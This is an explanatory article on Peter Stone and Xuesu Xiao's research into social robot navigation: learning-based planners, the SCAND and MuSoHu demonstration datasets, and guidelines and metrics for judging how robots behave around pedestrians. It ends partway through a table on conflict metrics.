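# Peter Stone and Xuesu Xiao's work on social robot navigation and its evaluation

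## Why is it hard for robots to move among people, and can learning help?

Social robot navigation is the problem of getting a mobile robot to its goal among people without endangering, annoying or confusing them. It arises for any robot that shares a hospital corridor, an office or a pavement with people. A robot that avoids furniture well can still navigate poorly around people.

When a robot and a person meet head-on in a corridor, the robot may steer toward one wall to get by while the person steps toward the same wall. Both then correct and head for the other wall. Two people usually show each other which way they will go with a glance or a turn of the shoulders. The robot often stops, and the person stops too because they can't tell what it will do next. They avoid a collision, but the robot has wasted the person's time and perhaps made them uneasy.

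Peter Stone, of the University of Texas at Austin and Sony AI, and Xuesu Xiao, who worked at Austin before moving to George Mason University, have co-written two surveys of the research. They also worked with Haresh Karnan on SCAND, a collection of recordings of people driving robots considerately around a campus. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2025), which they wrote with Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and 27 others, sets out how to judge a robot's conduct among people.

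### How a robot finds its way

Ordinary navigation, without the people, is a minimisation problem. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Motion planning and control for mobile robot navigation using machine learning*, write it like this:

A* = argmin J(E, s, g), taken over all possible sequences A of motion commands

The robot must get from s to g in an environment E. The cost J can include path length, travel time, closeness to obstacles or anything else the engineer cares about, and A* is the sequence of commands with the lowest cost. For all but short trips, there are far too many sequences to search in fine detail, so engineers split the job in two.

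A global planner picks a coarse route, usually as a series of waypoints on a map. A local planner then turns the next stretch of that route into speeds and turns, using what the sensors detect nearby. Xiao and colleagues compare this to a woman walking from her bedroom to the park. Before she sets out, she knows she will go down the hallway, out of the house and right at the second intersection, but she hasn't planned to step over the toys in the hallway. The widely used program move_base, part of the open-source Robot Operating System, follows this pattern.

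A system like this can treat a person as it treats a chair, as occupied space to avoid. If it replans often enough, it can even cope with a person who moves. But it doesn't model how the person responds to the robot. The robot's choice at one moment affects what a pedestrian does next, which affects the robot's next choice, and so on. In the head-on encounter, the robot's first swerve may have been sensible given where the person was walking. But the person was also responding to the robot, so the prediction that led to the swerve was out of date as soon as they both moved.

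The cost J is also hard to write down once people are involved. With a fixed safety margin around every human, a robot in a crowd would never get anywhere, because it has to come closer to people than the margin allows. The same problem arises when a robot and a person move in the same direction. Local customs matter too. In many places, people usually pass on the right. *Conflict Avoidance in Social Navigation* (Mirsky, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner from 2009 that weighs this custom against travel time. If its goal lies down a side hallway to the left, the robot may cut across in front of an oncoming person, because the shorter trip outweighs the breach of etiquette. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the person feels about it.

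People also infer a robot's intent from its motion. Roboticists distinguish predictable motion, which matches what an observer expects, from legible motion, which lets the observer work out where the robot is going. A collision-free path can still leave people unsure what the robot will do. Some classic planners produce erratic paths near obstacles that make a robot look confused. Mirsky and colleagues report one remedy, which is to change the robot's speed while keeping its path the same.

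The evidence is mixed on whether robots can solve these problems by copying people. One study in their survey found that people plan their paths in much the same way whether they are walking past a robot or a human. Another found that people were most comfortable with a robot moving at roughly 0.25 to 0.38 metres per second, while young people normally walk at about 1 metre per second. A robot that moves at human walking speed may therefore be too fast for comfort.

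### What counts as a conflict

Mirsky and colleagues call the corridor encounter a conflict, meaning that the robot and the pedestrian will collide unless at least one of them changes direction or speed. A conflict comes before every collision, but many conflicts end without contact.

They add that people can be wrong about where a robot is heading. If a person believes that the robot is about to hit them or come too close, that is also a conflict, even if the robot would have missed by a comfortable distance. So researchers can't count conflicts from a log of positions and speeds alone, and have to ask the people or at least watch them.

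Researchers also disagree on how close to a person is too close for a robot. One experiment in the survey set the threshold at 1 metre. Another found that people wanted an approaching robot to stay about 1.7 to 1.8 metres away, or slightly farther if they were sitting. Other researchers have treated 0.2 metres as comfortable. Two groups could therefore run the same robot down the same corridor and report quite different numbers of conflicts. Mirsky and colleagues name the lack of agreed criteria as one of the field's main gaps.

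The survey concentrates on work in which a robot drives itself to a goal, in the real world, with people (or animals) around. It sorts papers by seven attributes:

- the robot's role, which separates a robot that reacts to people from one that initiates the exchange
- the number of people and robots, or how densely they fill the space
- what the robot can sense
- the program that controls its motion
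- whether and how it communicates
- the type of experiment
- the type of agents that meet, such as a human and a robot, or two simulated robots

The last two matter more than they might seem to. Of 75 papers that the authors count at one point, 39 used simulation (elsewhere they put the total at 112). In many of those simulations, the pedestrians all follow the same program as the robot. This makes the test very easy, because the trouble in the corridor comes from two parties who don't share a rule for who goes where, and identical agents do share one. Laboratory experiments with real people have a different weakness, since the participants are often the roboticists who designed the robot.

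The paper also discusses the difference between resolving a conflict and preventing one. Someone walking through a crowd while looking at a phone resolves a conflict if they look up just in time and sidestep, and prevents one if they move early to an emptier part of the street. The two call for different behaviour from a robot, but telling them apart requires saying when a conflict becomes "imminent". The researchers found no clean way to do that, so they left the distinction out of their scheme.

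The survey groups algorithms for handling conflicts into three approaches. The robot can infer where the person is going and adapt. It can signal where it is going, so that the person adapts. Or it can mediate between the two sets of intentions, for example by sharing the effort of avoidance. In the survey's tables, nearly all the robots in the inference group are reactors, and nearly all those in the signalling group are initiators. Stone's laboratory worked on signalling.

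### Signals in the hallway

The computer science department at Austin keeps a fleet of service robots that drive through crowded hallways and often get in people's way. It had five robots in 2018 and was expecting two more. The most common failure was the one described above, in which a robot and a person who should have passed each other stopped face to face. In their slides, Fernandez, John and colleagues called this the Hallway Problem.

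Fernandez, John and colleagues (2018), in *Passive Demonstrations of Light-Based Robot Signals for Improved Human Interpretability*, fitted a robot's chassis with LEDs arranged like a car's turn signal and had it drive straight toward a person in a hallway. The lights were meant to show which side the robot would take. Participants didn't find them easy to interpret, even though nearly everyone knows what a turn signal is. One possible reason is that drivers use turn signals to announce a turn into another lane or street, and it is not obvious what a blinking light means on a robot indoors.

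The team used what they called a passive demonstration, in which the person watches the robot use its signal before having to rely on it, without any explanation. After that, people could make use of the lights. This helps in a building where the same people meet the same robots every day, but less in a shopping centre or an airport, where a passer-by may meet the robot once, with no chance to see the signal beforehand.

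A signal that people already use with each other would avoid the problem. Pedestrians look where they are about to walk, and other pedestrians use this. In a follow-up experiment in 2020, Justin Hart, Stone and others mounted a screen with a virtual head on the robot so that it could appear to look toward the side it would take. They compared it with a similar robot that had an LED turn signal. The results suggest that people notice the gaze and react to it.

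Other researchers had got less encouraging results. In one earlier experiment, a robot conveyed its intention with a mechanical signal but not with gaze. In another, rotating the robot's sensors to imitate gaze had no significant effect on how people perceived the robot, although the distance it kept did. In a third, conducted in virtual reality, eye contact from virtual walkers did not help people work out who was going where. However, people who watched videos of a robot approaching a T-junction were better at telling which way it would turn if its head pointed along the path it would take four seconds later. Mirsky and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the very different ways in which the teams built their signals. That is plausible, since a rotating sensor does not look much like a face. It also means that the 2020 result supports the particular robot head tested, rather than gaze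 cues in general.

Both Austin experiments took place in the laboratory with one robot and one person at a time. They tested the corridor encounter quite directly, but not what happens when several people come down the hallway and each has to work out whom the robot is looking at.

### What machine learning had achieved by 2022

Signals help people understand the robot, but they don't improve its judgement about where to drive. That judgement is hard to write down by hand, for the reasons above. Machine learning is attractive because considerate driving is much easier to demonstrate to a robot than to define. Xiao and colleagues examined 74 papers that used learning to move mobile robots, in simulation or in reality. For each, they asked how much of the classical system learning replaced and whether the result performed better than the classical system.

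At one extreme, called end-to-end learning, a neural network replaces the whole navigation system. It takes in camera images or lidar readings (distances measured with laser light) and outputs motion commands, without a separate map or planner. This takes little robotics engineering and avoids errors that spread from a map to a planner. But the network needs a lot of training data and is hard to debug. After a collision, an engineer can trace a classical system step by step to find the fault, but can't do that with a network trained on hundreds of thousands of examples.

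A more modest option is to replace only one of the two planners. Nearly all work of this type replaces the local planner. Xiao and his co-authors suggest that a goal a few metres away resembles the training data more closely than a distant one does.

The narrowest option keeps both planners and learns a component that they use. This can be the cost function, so that the planner prefers the kinds of paths that people prefer, or the planner's parameters, the settings that an expert otherwise tunes by hand, such as how much extra space to add around each obstacle. Xiao, Stone and others built a system called APPL that changes these settings as the robot drives, because a setting that is right for an open hall may leave the robot stuck at a doorway. APPL learned when to change them through trial and error and from people who drove the robot, took over when it went wrong or rated how it did. On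 two different robots, it did better than fixed settings, including those tuned by experts.

| What learning replaces | Papers | Beat a classical system at ordinary navigation | Papers on social navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole system | 43 | 0 | 11 |
| One planner | 13 (12 local, 1 global) | 3 | 2 |
| A component | 18 (14 cost functions or other representations, 4 parameters) | 5 | 11 |
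| Total | 74 | 8 | 24 |

The middle column stands out because only eight of the 46 papers on ordinary navigation improved on classical methods. Most of the other 38 compared learning algorithms only with each other, which is little help in deciding whether to use any of them on a robot. Fifteen of the 43 end-to-end systems could not drive to a chosen destination. They only kept a robot in its lane or away from the walls.

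Even the figure of eight is somewhat generous. According to the survey, two of the parameter-learning papers included no experiments on a real robot. In another case, the researchers' system beat a classical one, but they had fine-tuned only their own. Three of the eight were also by researchers who wrote the survey. That doesn't make them wrong, but the table's pattern, that learning does better the less it replaces, rests on a handful of papers, some by people who were already building hybrids.

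Learning had more to offer in social navigation, because classical planners performed less well there. The survey reports that a learned controller called CADRL reached its goal 26% faster than ORCA, a standard method in which robots avoid each other by each doing part of the swerving. Other learned systems did better than move_base around people. However, the CADRL result came from simulation, ORCA does not explicitly account for social behaviour, and time to the goal does not measure how pedestrians felt about the encounter. These results show that learning can help with mutual avoidance, but they are weak evidence that it improves a robot's manners.

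The authors recommended using learning to adapt the robot to its surroundings and classical components to enforce hard safety limits. Only 12 of the 74 learned systems offered any safety assurance, and all 12 got it from a classical component. The authors also asked researchers to test against properly tuned classical systems and to be honest about the time and effort their own systems require. Of the 74 learned systems, 73 needed manual tuning, although the long expert tuning required is the usual complaint about classical navigation. The other system searched for its settings automatically, which took 12 days.

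### What has changed since

The 2022 verdict is now out of date for social navigation. It describes a time when researchers were still showing that learned navigation was possible at all. Kabir and Mysorewala (2025), in *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots*, compare more than 100 systems that use deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from a reward. They conclude that these systems are significantly safer than traditional methods and more acceptable to people. Newer networks can also represent how people in a crowd affect each other, while earlier ones mostly treated each pedestrian separately.

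It is hard to say how large the improvement is because, as Kabir and Mysorewala point out, researchers evaluate their robots in different ways and the field has no standard social measures. They also find that behaviour learned in simulation still transfers poorly to real robots. Stone, Xiao and their co-authors had listed similar problems in both of their surveys. Kabir and Mysorewala's newer survey covers only navigation among people, so it doesn't show whether end-to-end learning has caught up on ordinary navigation.

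The advice to build hybrids has held up better than the verdict. Kabir and Mysorewala expect further progress to come from combined approaches. So do Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao (Ling Xiao of Hokkaido University, not Xuesu Xiao) in *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (2026), which examines models that take in images and text and answer in text. Such a model may recognise that two people are having a conversation and that the robot should go around them. But it can take anywhere from a few hundred milliseconds to several seconds to answer, while a robot among people has to update its motion about ten times a second. Cai and colleagues therefore have the model supply goals, preferences and limits to a conventional planner, which steers the robot and keeps using the last answer until a new one arrives.

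## What does the SCAND dataset teach a robot?

A robot can learn to drive considerately by trial and error, using a reward that an engineer has designed to be high when the robot drives well. It can also learn by copying a person who drives it well. Karnan, Nair and colleagues (2022) chose copying in *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)* because people find it easier to demonstrate considerate driving than to define it in a reward function.

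### Why not write a reward?

Stone had already studied how hand-written rewards go wrong for self-driving cars. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications in which cars learned to drive from a reward. Such a reward has to combine progress, collisions, traffic law, passenger comfort and the effects on everyone outside the car into one number. Its designers also have to decide whose interests count and how much, and the answer may differ by region.

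Thirteen of the 19 publications based rewards on rules of thumb about how to drive, when they should have measured the results of driving. One penalised lane changes, for example, although moving over a lane can be the safest response when a pedestrian near the car starts behaving unpredictably.

Pavements have fewer written rules than roads, so a reward for a delivery robot is probably even harder to write. A person who drives the robot by remote control makes all these trade-offs without having to state them. The operator, rather than the reward's designer, then decides whose interests count.

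### What the recordings contain

Four people, including Karnan and Nair, drove two robots around the University of Texas campus in Austin: Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, and the Jackal, a small wheeled robot from Clearpath. They recorded 138 drives, totalling 8.7 hours and 25 miles. They drove along sidewalks, roads and lawns and through buildings at busy times, and past the football stadium on two game days. The driver walked about two metres behind the robot and did not interact with the crowd.

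The totals give an average speed of almost 1.3 metres per second, more than three times the robot speed that people found most comfortable in one experiment Mirsky and colleagues surveyed. A robot that copies these drivers will also copy their speed. The SCAND team reports no ratings from the people its robots passed.

Both robots carried a lidar scanning ten times a second, a forward-facing colour camera, and an inertial sensor for acceleration and rotation. The Jackal also had a stereo camera, and Spot had five more cameras around its body. The team recorded the joystick commands (forward speed and rate of turn) along with the sensor data. SCAND suits imitation because it pairs what the robot sensed at each moment with what a considerate driver did. The team did not mark where people are in the images, so researchers have to detect them before measuring how close the robot came to anyone.

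Each drive is labeled with the social interactions that occurred in it, from a list of twelve. The most common label is "with traffic", which appears 74 times, followed by "sidewalk" with 57. "Against traffic", the closest match to the head-on meeting in the corridor, appears only 22 times, and "blind corner" and "crossing stationary queue" appear 6 times each. SCAND therefore gives a robot many examples of moving with traffic but very few of some of the situations where it is most likely to startle somebody.

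### Two drivers on one street

The SCAND paper reports three experiments on the Spot recordings. The first tested whether there is more than one considerate way to drive through a scene. It used sixteen drives by two of the drivers along Speedway, a campus street. A neural network was trained on twelve of the drives to recognise who was driving from ten seconds of lidar images, inertial readings and joystick commands, along with the path the robot took next. On the other four drives, it picked the right driver 74.48% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Both people had driven considerately, so the paper concludes that there is more than one considerate strategy.

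The conclusion is probably right, but the classifier is weak evidence for it. One driver may simply have been more abrupt with the joystick, even on an empty street. The paper says that many of the ten-second clips contain no interaction that would set the drivers apart. Conditions such as crowd density may also have differed between drives, and with only four test drives it is hard to rule out that the network picked up on those differences. The experiment also assumes that both styles were acceptable. It would have been more convincing to put both drivers through the same encounter and ask the pedestrian about each.

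If there really are several good strategies, simple copying has a problem. Behaviour cloning trains a network π to output the command a that the driver gave when the robot sensed s. In the version used here, training minimises the average of

‖π(s) − a‖²

over all recorded moments. The best answer to a squared error is an average. If half the drivers went left around a person and half went right, the average command is to drive straight at the person.

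This may matter less in practice than it seems. In *Ratatouille*, Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues (2025) added a left-right mirror image of every recording to the data they used to train cloned controllers, so the data contained both options. A network that predicted speeds and turns directly still succeeded in 93.5% of simulated runs, compared with 98.1% for a version that first chose between left, straight and right.

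### Copying the route

For their second experiment, Karnan and colleagues trained one network to act as both the global and the local planner. It takes in two seconds of lidar and inertial data, plus the route and speeds that move_base would choose for the next ten metres. It predicts the driver's path over that stretch and the next 20 joystick commands.

The authors scored the predicted path by its Hausdorff distance from the path that the driver took. For two paths P and Q, this is

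H(P, Q) = max { max d(p, Q) over all p in P, max d(q, P) over all q in Q }

where d(p, Q) is the distance from the point p to the nearest point of Q. In other words, it is the largest gap between the two paths. If they coincide except for one detour of a metre, the Hausdorff distance is about a metre, while the average gap might be only a few centimetres. This makes it good at catching a single bad swerve.

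On drives held back from training, the average distance was 1.25 for move_base and 0.26 for the network. The paper gives no unit, but metres would fit. In one example, a person walks across the robot's path. The move_base route turns toward where the person is about to be, while the network's route stays close to the driver's.

This is a large improvement, but some improvement was to be expected. The network had trained on these drivers and had the move_base route as a starting point, so it only needed to learn the correction. Part of that correction may have nothing to do with people. If the drivers kept to the right on an empty path and move_base didn't, learning to keep right would also improve the score.

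The measure is also hard to reconcile with the first experiment, because if several strategies are acceptable, a path can be far from this driver's and still be polite. Finally, the pedestrians in a recording reacted to the human driver, and they can't react to a path that the network only predicts.

### Fourteen people in a laboratory

The third experiment did test the network with people. Fourteen participants each went through two staged indoor encounters with Spot, once with each planner. In one, the participant stood still five metres ahead of the robot, which had to reach a point five metres behind them. In the other, the two faced each other ten metres apart and swapped places. The team randomised the order of the planners. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated how safe they felt and how "socially compliant" the robot was, meaning how considerate it was of their presence.

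| | Cloned planner, mean (standard deviation) | move_base, mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Social compliance | 4.39 (0.99) | 2.86 (0.82) |
| Safety | 4.71 (0.70) | 2.89 (1.18) |

Both differences were statistically significant, at p < 0.001. The reported test appears to treat all 56 ratings on each question as independent, although each participant gave four of them. Someone who likes the cloned planner in one encounter will probably like it in the other, so the ratings provide less information than ratings from 56 separate people would. But the differences are large enough to remain significant. Even if each participant counts only once per planner, both differences are more than four standard errors, based on the published standard deviations.

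The choice of baseline matters more. Nobody designed move_base to be considerate, and the researchers say they expected it to lose. The videos on UT Austin's *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)* page show what the participants were reacting to. Under move_base, the robot reached its goal but passed very close to the person, while the cloned planner left plenty of room. An engineer could probably have got much of that room by enlarging the margin that move_base keeps around obstacles. Without a comparison against move_base adjusted in this way, it is unclear whether people liked the robot's learned social behavior or just the extra distance. Xiao and Stone's own machine learning survey calls for that kind of comparison.

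The study shows that a network trained on recordings of a busy campus can steer a real robot around a person indoors and leave that person feeling safe. But one person in an open room is an easy case, and Karnan and colleagues say that the harder situations in SCAND may need better imitation learning algorithms. They also ran the cloned planner outdoors on Speedway, where it avoided pedestrians, vehicles and a construction area, but they report no ratings or success rate for that test.

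Han and colleagues, at the University of Toronto, later tried SCAND's cloning method in a harder setting, with four to six people around a Jackal robot. Over 24 runs, it had a success rate of 0.25 and 0.08 collisions per metre, many of them head-on. Their own cloning method had a success rate of 0.79 and 0.01 collisions per metre. They don't state whether they trained SCAND's method on SCAND's recordings or on their own 11 hours of driving, so the result is evidence against SCAND's method but not necessarily against its data.

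Plain cloning with Han and colleagues' own network had a success rate of only 0.38, and they doubled that without collecting new data, which suggests that the data may not be the main obstacle. One of the most useful changes was mirroring the examples, which doubles their number. But mirroring also pairs every pass on the right with one on the left, so the robot can no longer learn from the recordings which side people prefer.

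A cloned planner also lacks the safety guarantees of a classical one. Karnan's dissertation, *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024), gives this as a reason not to rely on one everywhere, and then combines the two types.

### What the drivers could not show

Good drivers rarely get into trouble, so SCAND has few examples of what to avoid. To help fill this gap, Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2025), in *HALO*, had people look at about 107,000 frames from 25 SCAND drives and answer simple questions about the robot's view, such as whether the robot could turn left or speed up, or was in danger. They added about 100 short recordings that would have ended in a collision or other unsafe behaviour if the robot had carried on. They then used all this data to train a model that scores possible actions. This model is again a reward function, but one shaped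 by people's judgements.

They then compared the learned reward with a hand-written one, using the same learning algorithm for both, in three settings with ten runs each. With the learned reward, the robot reached its goal without a collision in 80%, 90% and 80% of runs. With the hand-written one, it did so in 50%, 10% and 0%. This supports the SCAND team's view that considerate driving is hard to write down, but less strongly than it appears to, because the hand-written reward covered only distance to the goal, distance to obstacles and smoothness, so it didn't distinguish people from furniture.

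SCAND also comes from a single city, Austin. Karnan and colleagues warn that it may contain regional habits, such as keeping to the right and overtaking on the left. Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026), including Xiao, show in *ACME* that passing habits do differ between countries. Their dataset covers eight sites in five countries and includes overhead video of pedestrians. People mostly passed each other on the right in the United States and Germany but tended to pass on the left in Japan and Singapore, though less clearly in narrow corridors. A robot that had learned Austin's habits perfectly would therefore often pick the wrong side in Japan or Singapore.

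The ACME team also compared the robots' surroundings and found that SCAND has more scenes with many pedestrians, but in ACME pedestrians are more often close to the robot and there is less free space to drive into. So the crowds in SCAND may give a robot less practice at squeezing past people than their size suggests.

Passers-by may also have watched the driver, who was two metres behind the robot, to work out where the robot was going, or given way to the driver instead of the robot. ACME's remote operators stayed as far away as they safely could, so that the robot would seem to be driving itself. Some ACME sites used suitcase-shaped robots that a person holds by the handle, and Marpally and colleagues found that pedestrians at those sites responded mainly to the person. SCAND's drivers were less conspicuous than the people holding those handles, but pedestrians may still react differently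 to a robot on its own than they did to the one in the recordings.

### MuSoHu: demonstrations without a robot

Xiao's group at George Mason University instead collected data without a robot. For *Toward Human-Like Social Robot Navigation* (2023), Nguyen, Nazeri and colleagues put a lidar, a stereo camera, a 360-degree camera and microphones on a helmet and had people wear it as they walked to their destinations. The resulting dataset, MuSoHu, contains about 20 hours and 100 kilometres of walking by 13 people, in about 300 trials on the university's campus and around Washington, DC.

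This is much cheaper than taking a robot out with an operator, and other groups can copy the helmet and record in their own countries. It also let the team vary something that SCAND holds no record of. On many routes, the same walk appears three times, in a casual, a neutral and a rushed version, because people accept different behaviour from someone who is late. The walkers could ride lifts and escalators as well, and they met many more of the situations that are rare in SCAND:

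| Label | SCAND (138 drives) | MuSoHu (about 300 walks) |
|---|---|---|
| With traffic | 74 | 170 |
| Against traffic | 22 | 210 |
| Overtaking | 14 | 100 |
| Large crowds | 27 | 45 |
| Blind corner | 6 | 90 |
| Crossing a stationary queue | 6 | 50 |

MuSoHu has no joystick commands to record, so Nguyen and colleagues had to estimate the walker's speed and rate of turn from changes in the helmet's position, and smooth out the bounce of each step. The lidar sits higher than it would on most robots, and a person can make movements that a wheeled robot can't. Most importantly, everyone in the recordings is reacting to another person, so although MuSoHu avoids the problem of the driver behind the robot, it can't show how people treat a robot.

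As a first check, the team trained a controller to imitate ten of the walks and ran it on a four-legged robot and on a wheeled one that steers like a car. Both robots avoided obstacles, which shows some transfer from a walking person to a machine. However, the team reports no success rate and did not ask anyone how considerate the robots were.

Since then, researchers have added explanations to both datasets. An extension of SCAND called SNEI has 810 short conversations about what is happening in a scene and what the robot should do. *MUSON* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which Xiao co-authored, does something similar with 10,110 samples from MuSoHu. An AI model drafted a description, a prediction, a line of reasoning, an action and an explanation for each sample, and nine experts checked and revised them. The experts chose the action they judged most appropriate, which may differ from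 what the walker did. A robot trained on MUSON therefore learns from the experts' judgments as well as from how people walked.

SCAND is still in use. *Tiresias* (2026) includes it among five ground-robot datasets in a benchmark for world models, which predict how a scene will develop. *Co-training with Ego-centric Video and Demonstration for Robot Navigation Task* (2026) still describes direct transfer from human walking videos to robots as difficult, because the viewpoint and motion differ. To address this, it converts the videos into robot commands and trains on them together with recordings from real robots.

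## How should a robot's behaviour among people be judged?

The SCAND team judged its planner partly by how closely its path matched a human driver's and partly by ratings from 14 people. Other teams count collisions, time the trip or record how close the robot comes to people. Researchers use close to a hundred measures in all.

Francis and colleagues wanted to make such results comparable. Their paper grew out of the 2022 Social Navigation Symposium, where researchers held quite different views of what social navigation was. Anthony Francis and Claudia Pérez-D'Arpino led the writing, and the participants formed working groups. Stone joined the groups on definition and datasets, and Xiao joined those on benchmarks and datasets.

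### What makes navigation social

They define a socially navigating robot as one that reaches its goals while adjusting its behaviour so that the experience of the people and robots around it gets no worse, or even improves. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe it as a robot that lets others achieve their own goals, which isn't quite the same. A robot that rushes up behind someone and swerves past at the last moment may not delay that person, but it makes the walk less pleasant. The definition based on experience fits the rest of the paper better, but it is harder to test because the tester has to ask people how they felt.

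The authors break the definition down into eight principles:

- safety: do not harm people, other robots or the surroundings
- comfort: do not cause annoyance or stress
- legibility: let others see what the robot is trying to do
- politeness: be considerate, both in movement (not cutting people off) and in communication (saying "excuse me")
- social competency: follow local norms, such as which side to pass on
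- understanding other agents: predict what others will do and make room for it
- proactivity: take the initiative to prevent or end a deadlock, for example by inviting someone to enter the lift first
- contextual appropriateness: behave in a way that suits the place, the task and the people

The first seven are extra objectives for the robot, and the context sets how much each one counts. Written as a formula, the robot would minimise

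J₀ + w₁(c)·J₁ + … + w₇(c)·J₇

where J₀ is the ordinary cost of navigation, J₁ to J₇ measure how badly the robot does on the seven principles, and the weights w depend on the context c. The paper's example is a hospital robot. If it is delivering mail, it should hang back and let people pass. If it is a crash cart taking an emergency drug to a doctor, getting there matters more than politeness.

Francis and his co-authors don't supply the seven costs or the weights, so a designer can use the principles to decide what to think about but not to rank two robots. The principles also overlap. A robot that moves more legibly may also be safer and more comfortable to be around, so a simple sum would count some improvements two or three times.

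### From scenario to questionnaire

An evaluation starts with the choice of encounters. Francis and colleagues propose describing each one on a scenario card, a standard form that lets another group find the same encounter in its recordings or stage it in its own building. Their example, Frontal Approach, is the head-on meeting in the corridor.

| Field | Frontal Approach |
|---|---|
| Space | Wide enough for the robot and the person to pass |
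| Robot's task | Go from one side of the space to the other |
| Person's behaviour | Walk in the opposite direction |
| Success measures | Success rate, no collisions |
| Quality measures | Comfort, legibility, politeness |
| Ideal outcome | The robot goes around the person in an acceptable way |
| Failures | The robot hits the person or runs out of time |
| How to recognise it | The two face each other and start moving toward each other, with room to pass |

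The definition is deliberately loose. The encounter still counts if the person stops to answer the phone, because people do that in real corridors. The card also doesn't define "acceptable way", so the tester has to find out from people what is acceptable.

Before that, the tester runs the robot's program in simulation, where nobody can get hurt, and uses computed metrics to weed out bad versions. Under the guidelines, testers should include a crude baseline, such as a planner that drives straight ahead and stops at obstacles. If a sophisticated planner barely beats it, either the scenario is too easy or the metrics leave out something that matters. Testers should also report the thresholds they used. They should report the spread of the results as well as the average, because a robot that is nearly always considerate but occasionally terrifies someone can have an excellent average.

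Real people then encounter the remaining versions and rate them. Testers should use a validated questionnaire, meaning researchers have checked that its questions measure what they should and give stable answers.

As a rule of thumb, the authors suggest at least 30 runs on a real robot. SCAND's user study came close, with 28 per planner. If ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of about 1.2, then 30 runs for each of two robots give a standard error of about 0.3 points on the difference between them. That is enough to detect a large difference in how people rate the robots, but 30 runs are too few to judge safety. A robot that hits someone once in every 50 encounters has a better than even chance of completing all 30 without a collision. Thirty runs with the same volunteer also give less evidence of how people in general would respond than runs with 30 different people.

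Xiao had already helped design a test of this kind, published in 2022 by Pirk, Lee and colleagues as *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies*. The test consisted of five encounters in an office building: a frontal approach, two kinds of intersection, a narrow doorway and a blind corner. Right after each run, the participant rated four or five statements, such as "The robot obstructed my path", from 1 to 5. In the frontal approach, a conventional controller averaged 2.2 over 20 runs, and the same controller guided by a network trained on 300 demonstrations averaged 4.3.

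It helps to ask the person who was there. In one run at the blind corner, the robot drove onto the participant's foot. An onlooker would hardly have noticed, but the participant strongly agreed that the robot had nearly collided with them.

The evidence that the protocol gives repeatable results is weaker. Three participants gave the conventional controller similar averages in the frontal approach (2.5, 2.7 and 2.8), but three people are too few to represent the public. The location also seems to have mattered, since the same controller averaged 2.1 at one intersection and 1.3 at another, with ten runs at each. The researchers also told participants in the frontal approach that the robot should yield. This makes the ratings more consistent, but it means they partly measure whether the robot met the expectation the researchers had set.

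Later teams at Google revised the questionnaire using Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that shows whether the answers to different questions rise and fall together. It can expose a badly worded question. But answers can move together because some participants like robots, so a high alpha doesn't prove that the questions measure politeness.

Francis and colleagues reviewed nine benchmarks and protocols and found that none used fully validated instruments. Validation was in progress for this protocol, and the other eight had no validation.

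### Two robots in a corridor

An example with invented numbers shows how much a robot's evaluation depends on the metric. A robot has to travel 10 metres down a corridor at 1 metre per second. A person starts at the far end and walks toward it along the same line at the same speed. To keep the arithmetic simple, both are points.

Robot A drives straight ahead. When it is 1 metre away, the person jumps aside and stands 0.4 metres from the robot's line until it has gone by. Robot B turns when the person is 6 metres away, moves 1 metre to the side, passes the person and then returns to its line. It covers 2 metres of corridor on each diagonal, so its path is 10.47 metres long.

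Success weighted by path length (SPL), the usual score for ordinary navigation, is

SPL = S × L / max(P, L)

where S is 1 if the robot reaches its goal and 0 if it doesn't, L is the length of the shortest path and P is the length of the path it took. Time to collision is how long it would take the two to meet if both kept their current speed and direction, and the tester reports the lowest value during the run. Personal space compliance is the share of time for which the robot stays out of the person's personal space.

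| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| SPL | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Minimum distance to the person | 0.4 m | 1.0 m |
| Minimum time to collision | 0.5 s | 3.0 s |
| Personal space compliance | 94% | 100% |

Robot A gets a perfect SPL because it took the shortest possible path, and the formula doesn't account for the person who had to jump. Robot B scores better on the other three metrics.

Personal space compliance comes from a simulated contest, Stanford's *iGibson Challenge 2022* (2022), whose rules define it as the percentage of timesteps at which the robot is at least 0.5 metres from pedestrians, so higher is better. The table in the guidelines instead describes it as the part of the path on which the robot is *under* the distance threshold. That would give Robot A 6% and Robot B 0%, so the robot that intruded more on personal space would have the higher "compliance".

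Even with the right definition, the metric is lenient. Robot A spends only 0.6 seconds of a 10-second run too close to the person. If the same encounter happened during a 100-second trip, the robot's compliance would be 99.4%.

Stanford also dropped SPL from the social part of the contest, because a robot could earn a perfect score by waiting for every pedestrian to leave before it moved. The replacement metric compares the robot's travel time with that of a reference program. The contest's pedestrians never gave way to the robot, so Robot A would have hit the person and failed the run. Robot A's result can therefore depend heavily on how readily the simulated people are programmed to give way.

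### Who got out of the way?

Robot A's time to collision is very low only because the person waited so long to step aside. If they had moved earlier, the robot would have looked much safer without behaving any better.

In *Spotting the Unfriendly Robot*, Wenzel and Probst (2025) simulated a robot and a person who started 20 metres apart and swapped places. Each either avoided the other early or ignored the other completely. When the robot ignored a considerate person, the minimum time to collision was 3.63 seconds, compared with 4.79 when both were considerate. Both values are well above what researchers usually treat as critical. The robot was in the person's personal space for 11% of the time in one case and 10% in the other. The inconsiderate robot even scored better on smoothness, because it never swerved.

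Wenzel and Probst propose two new metrics that follow the conflict itself. At each moment, they predict how close the two will come if neither changes speed or direction. If that distance is d and the two have radii r₁ and r₂, the conflict potential is

C = max(0, 1 − d / (r₁ + r₂))

The conflict potential C is 1 when two agents are heading straight for each other and 0 when they will miss. Conflict intensity is C added up over the whole encounter, so it is lower if an agent resolves the conflict early. An agent's responsibility is the share of the initial conflict potential that it removes. Wenzel and Probst calculate this by comparing C at each step with what it would have been if that agent had kept its previous velocity.

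| | Conflict intensity | Robot's responsibility | Person's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither avoids the other | 10.26 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the person avoids | 4.91 | 0 | 1 |
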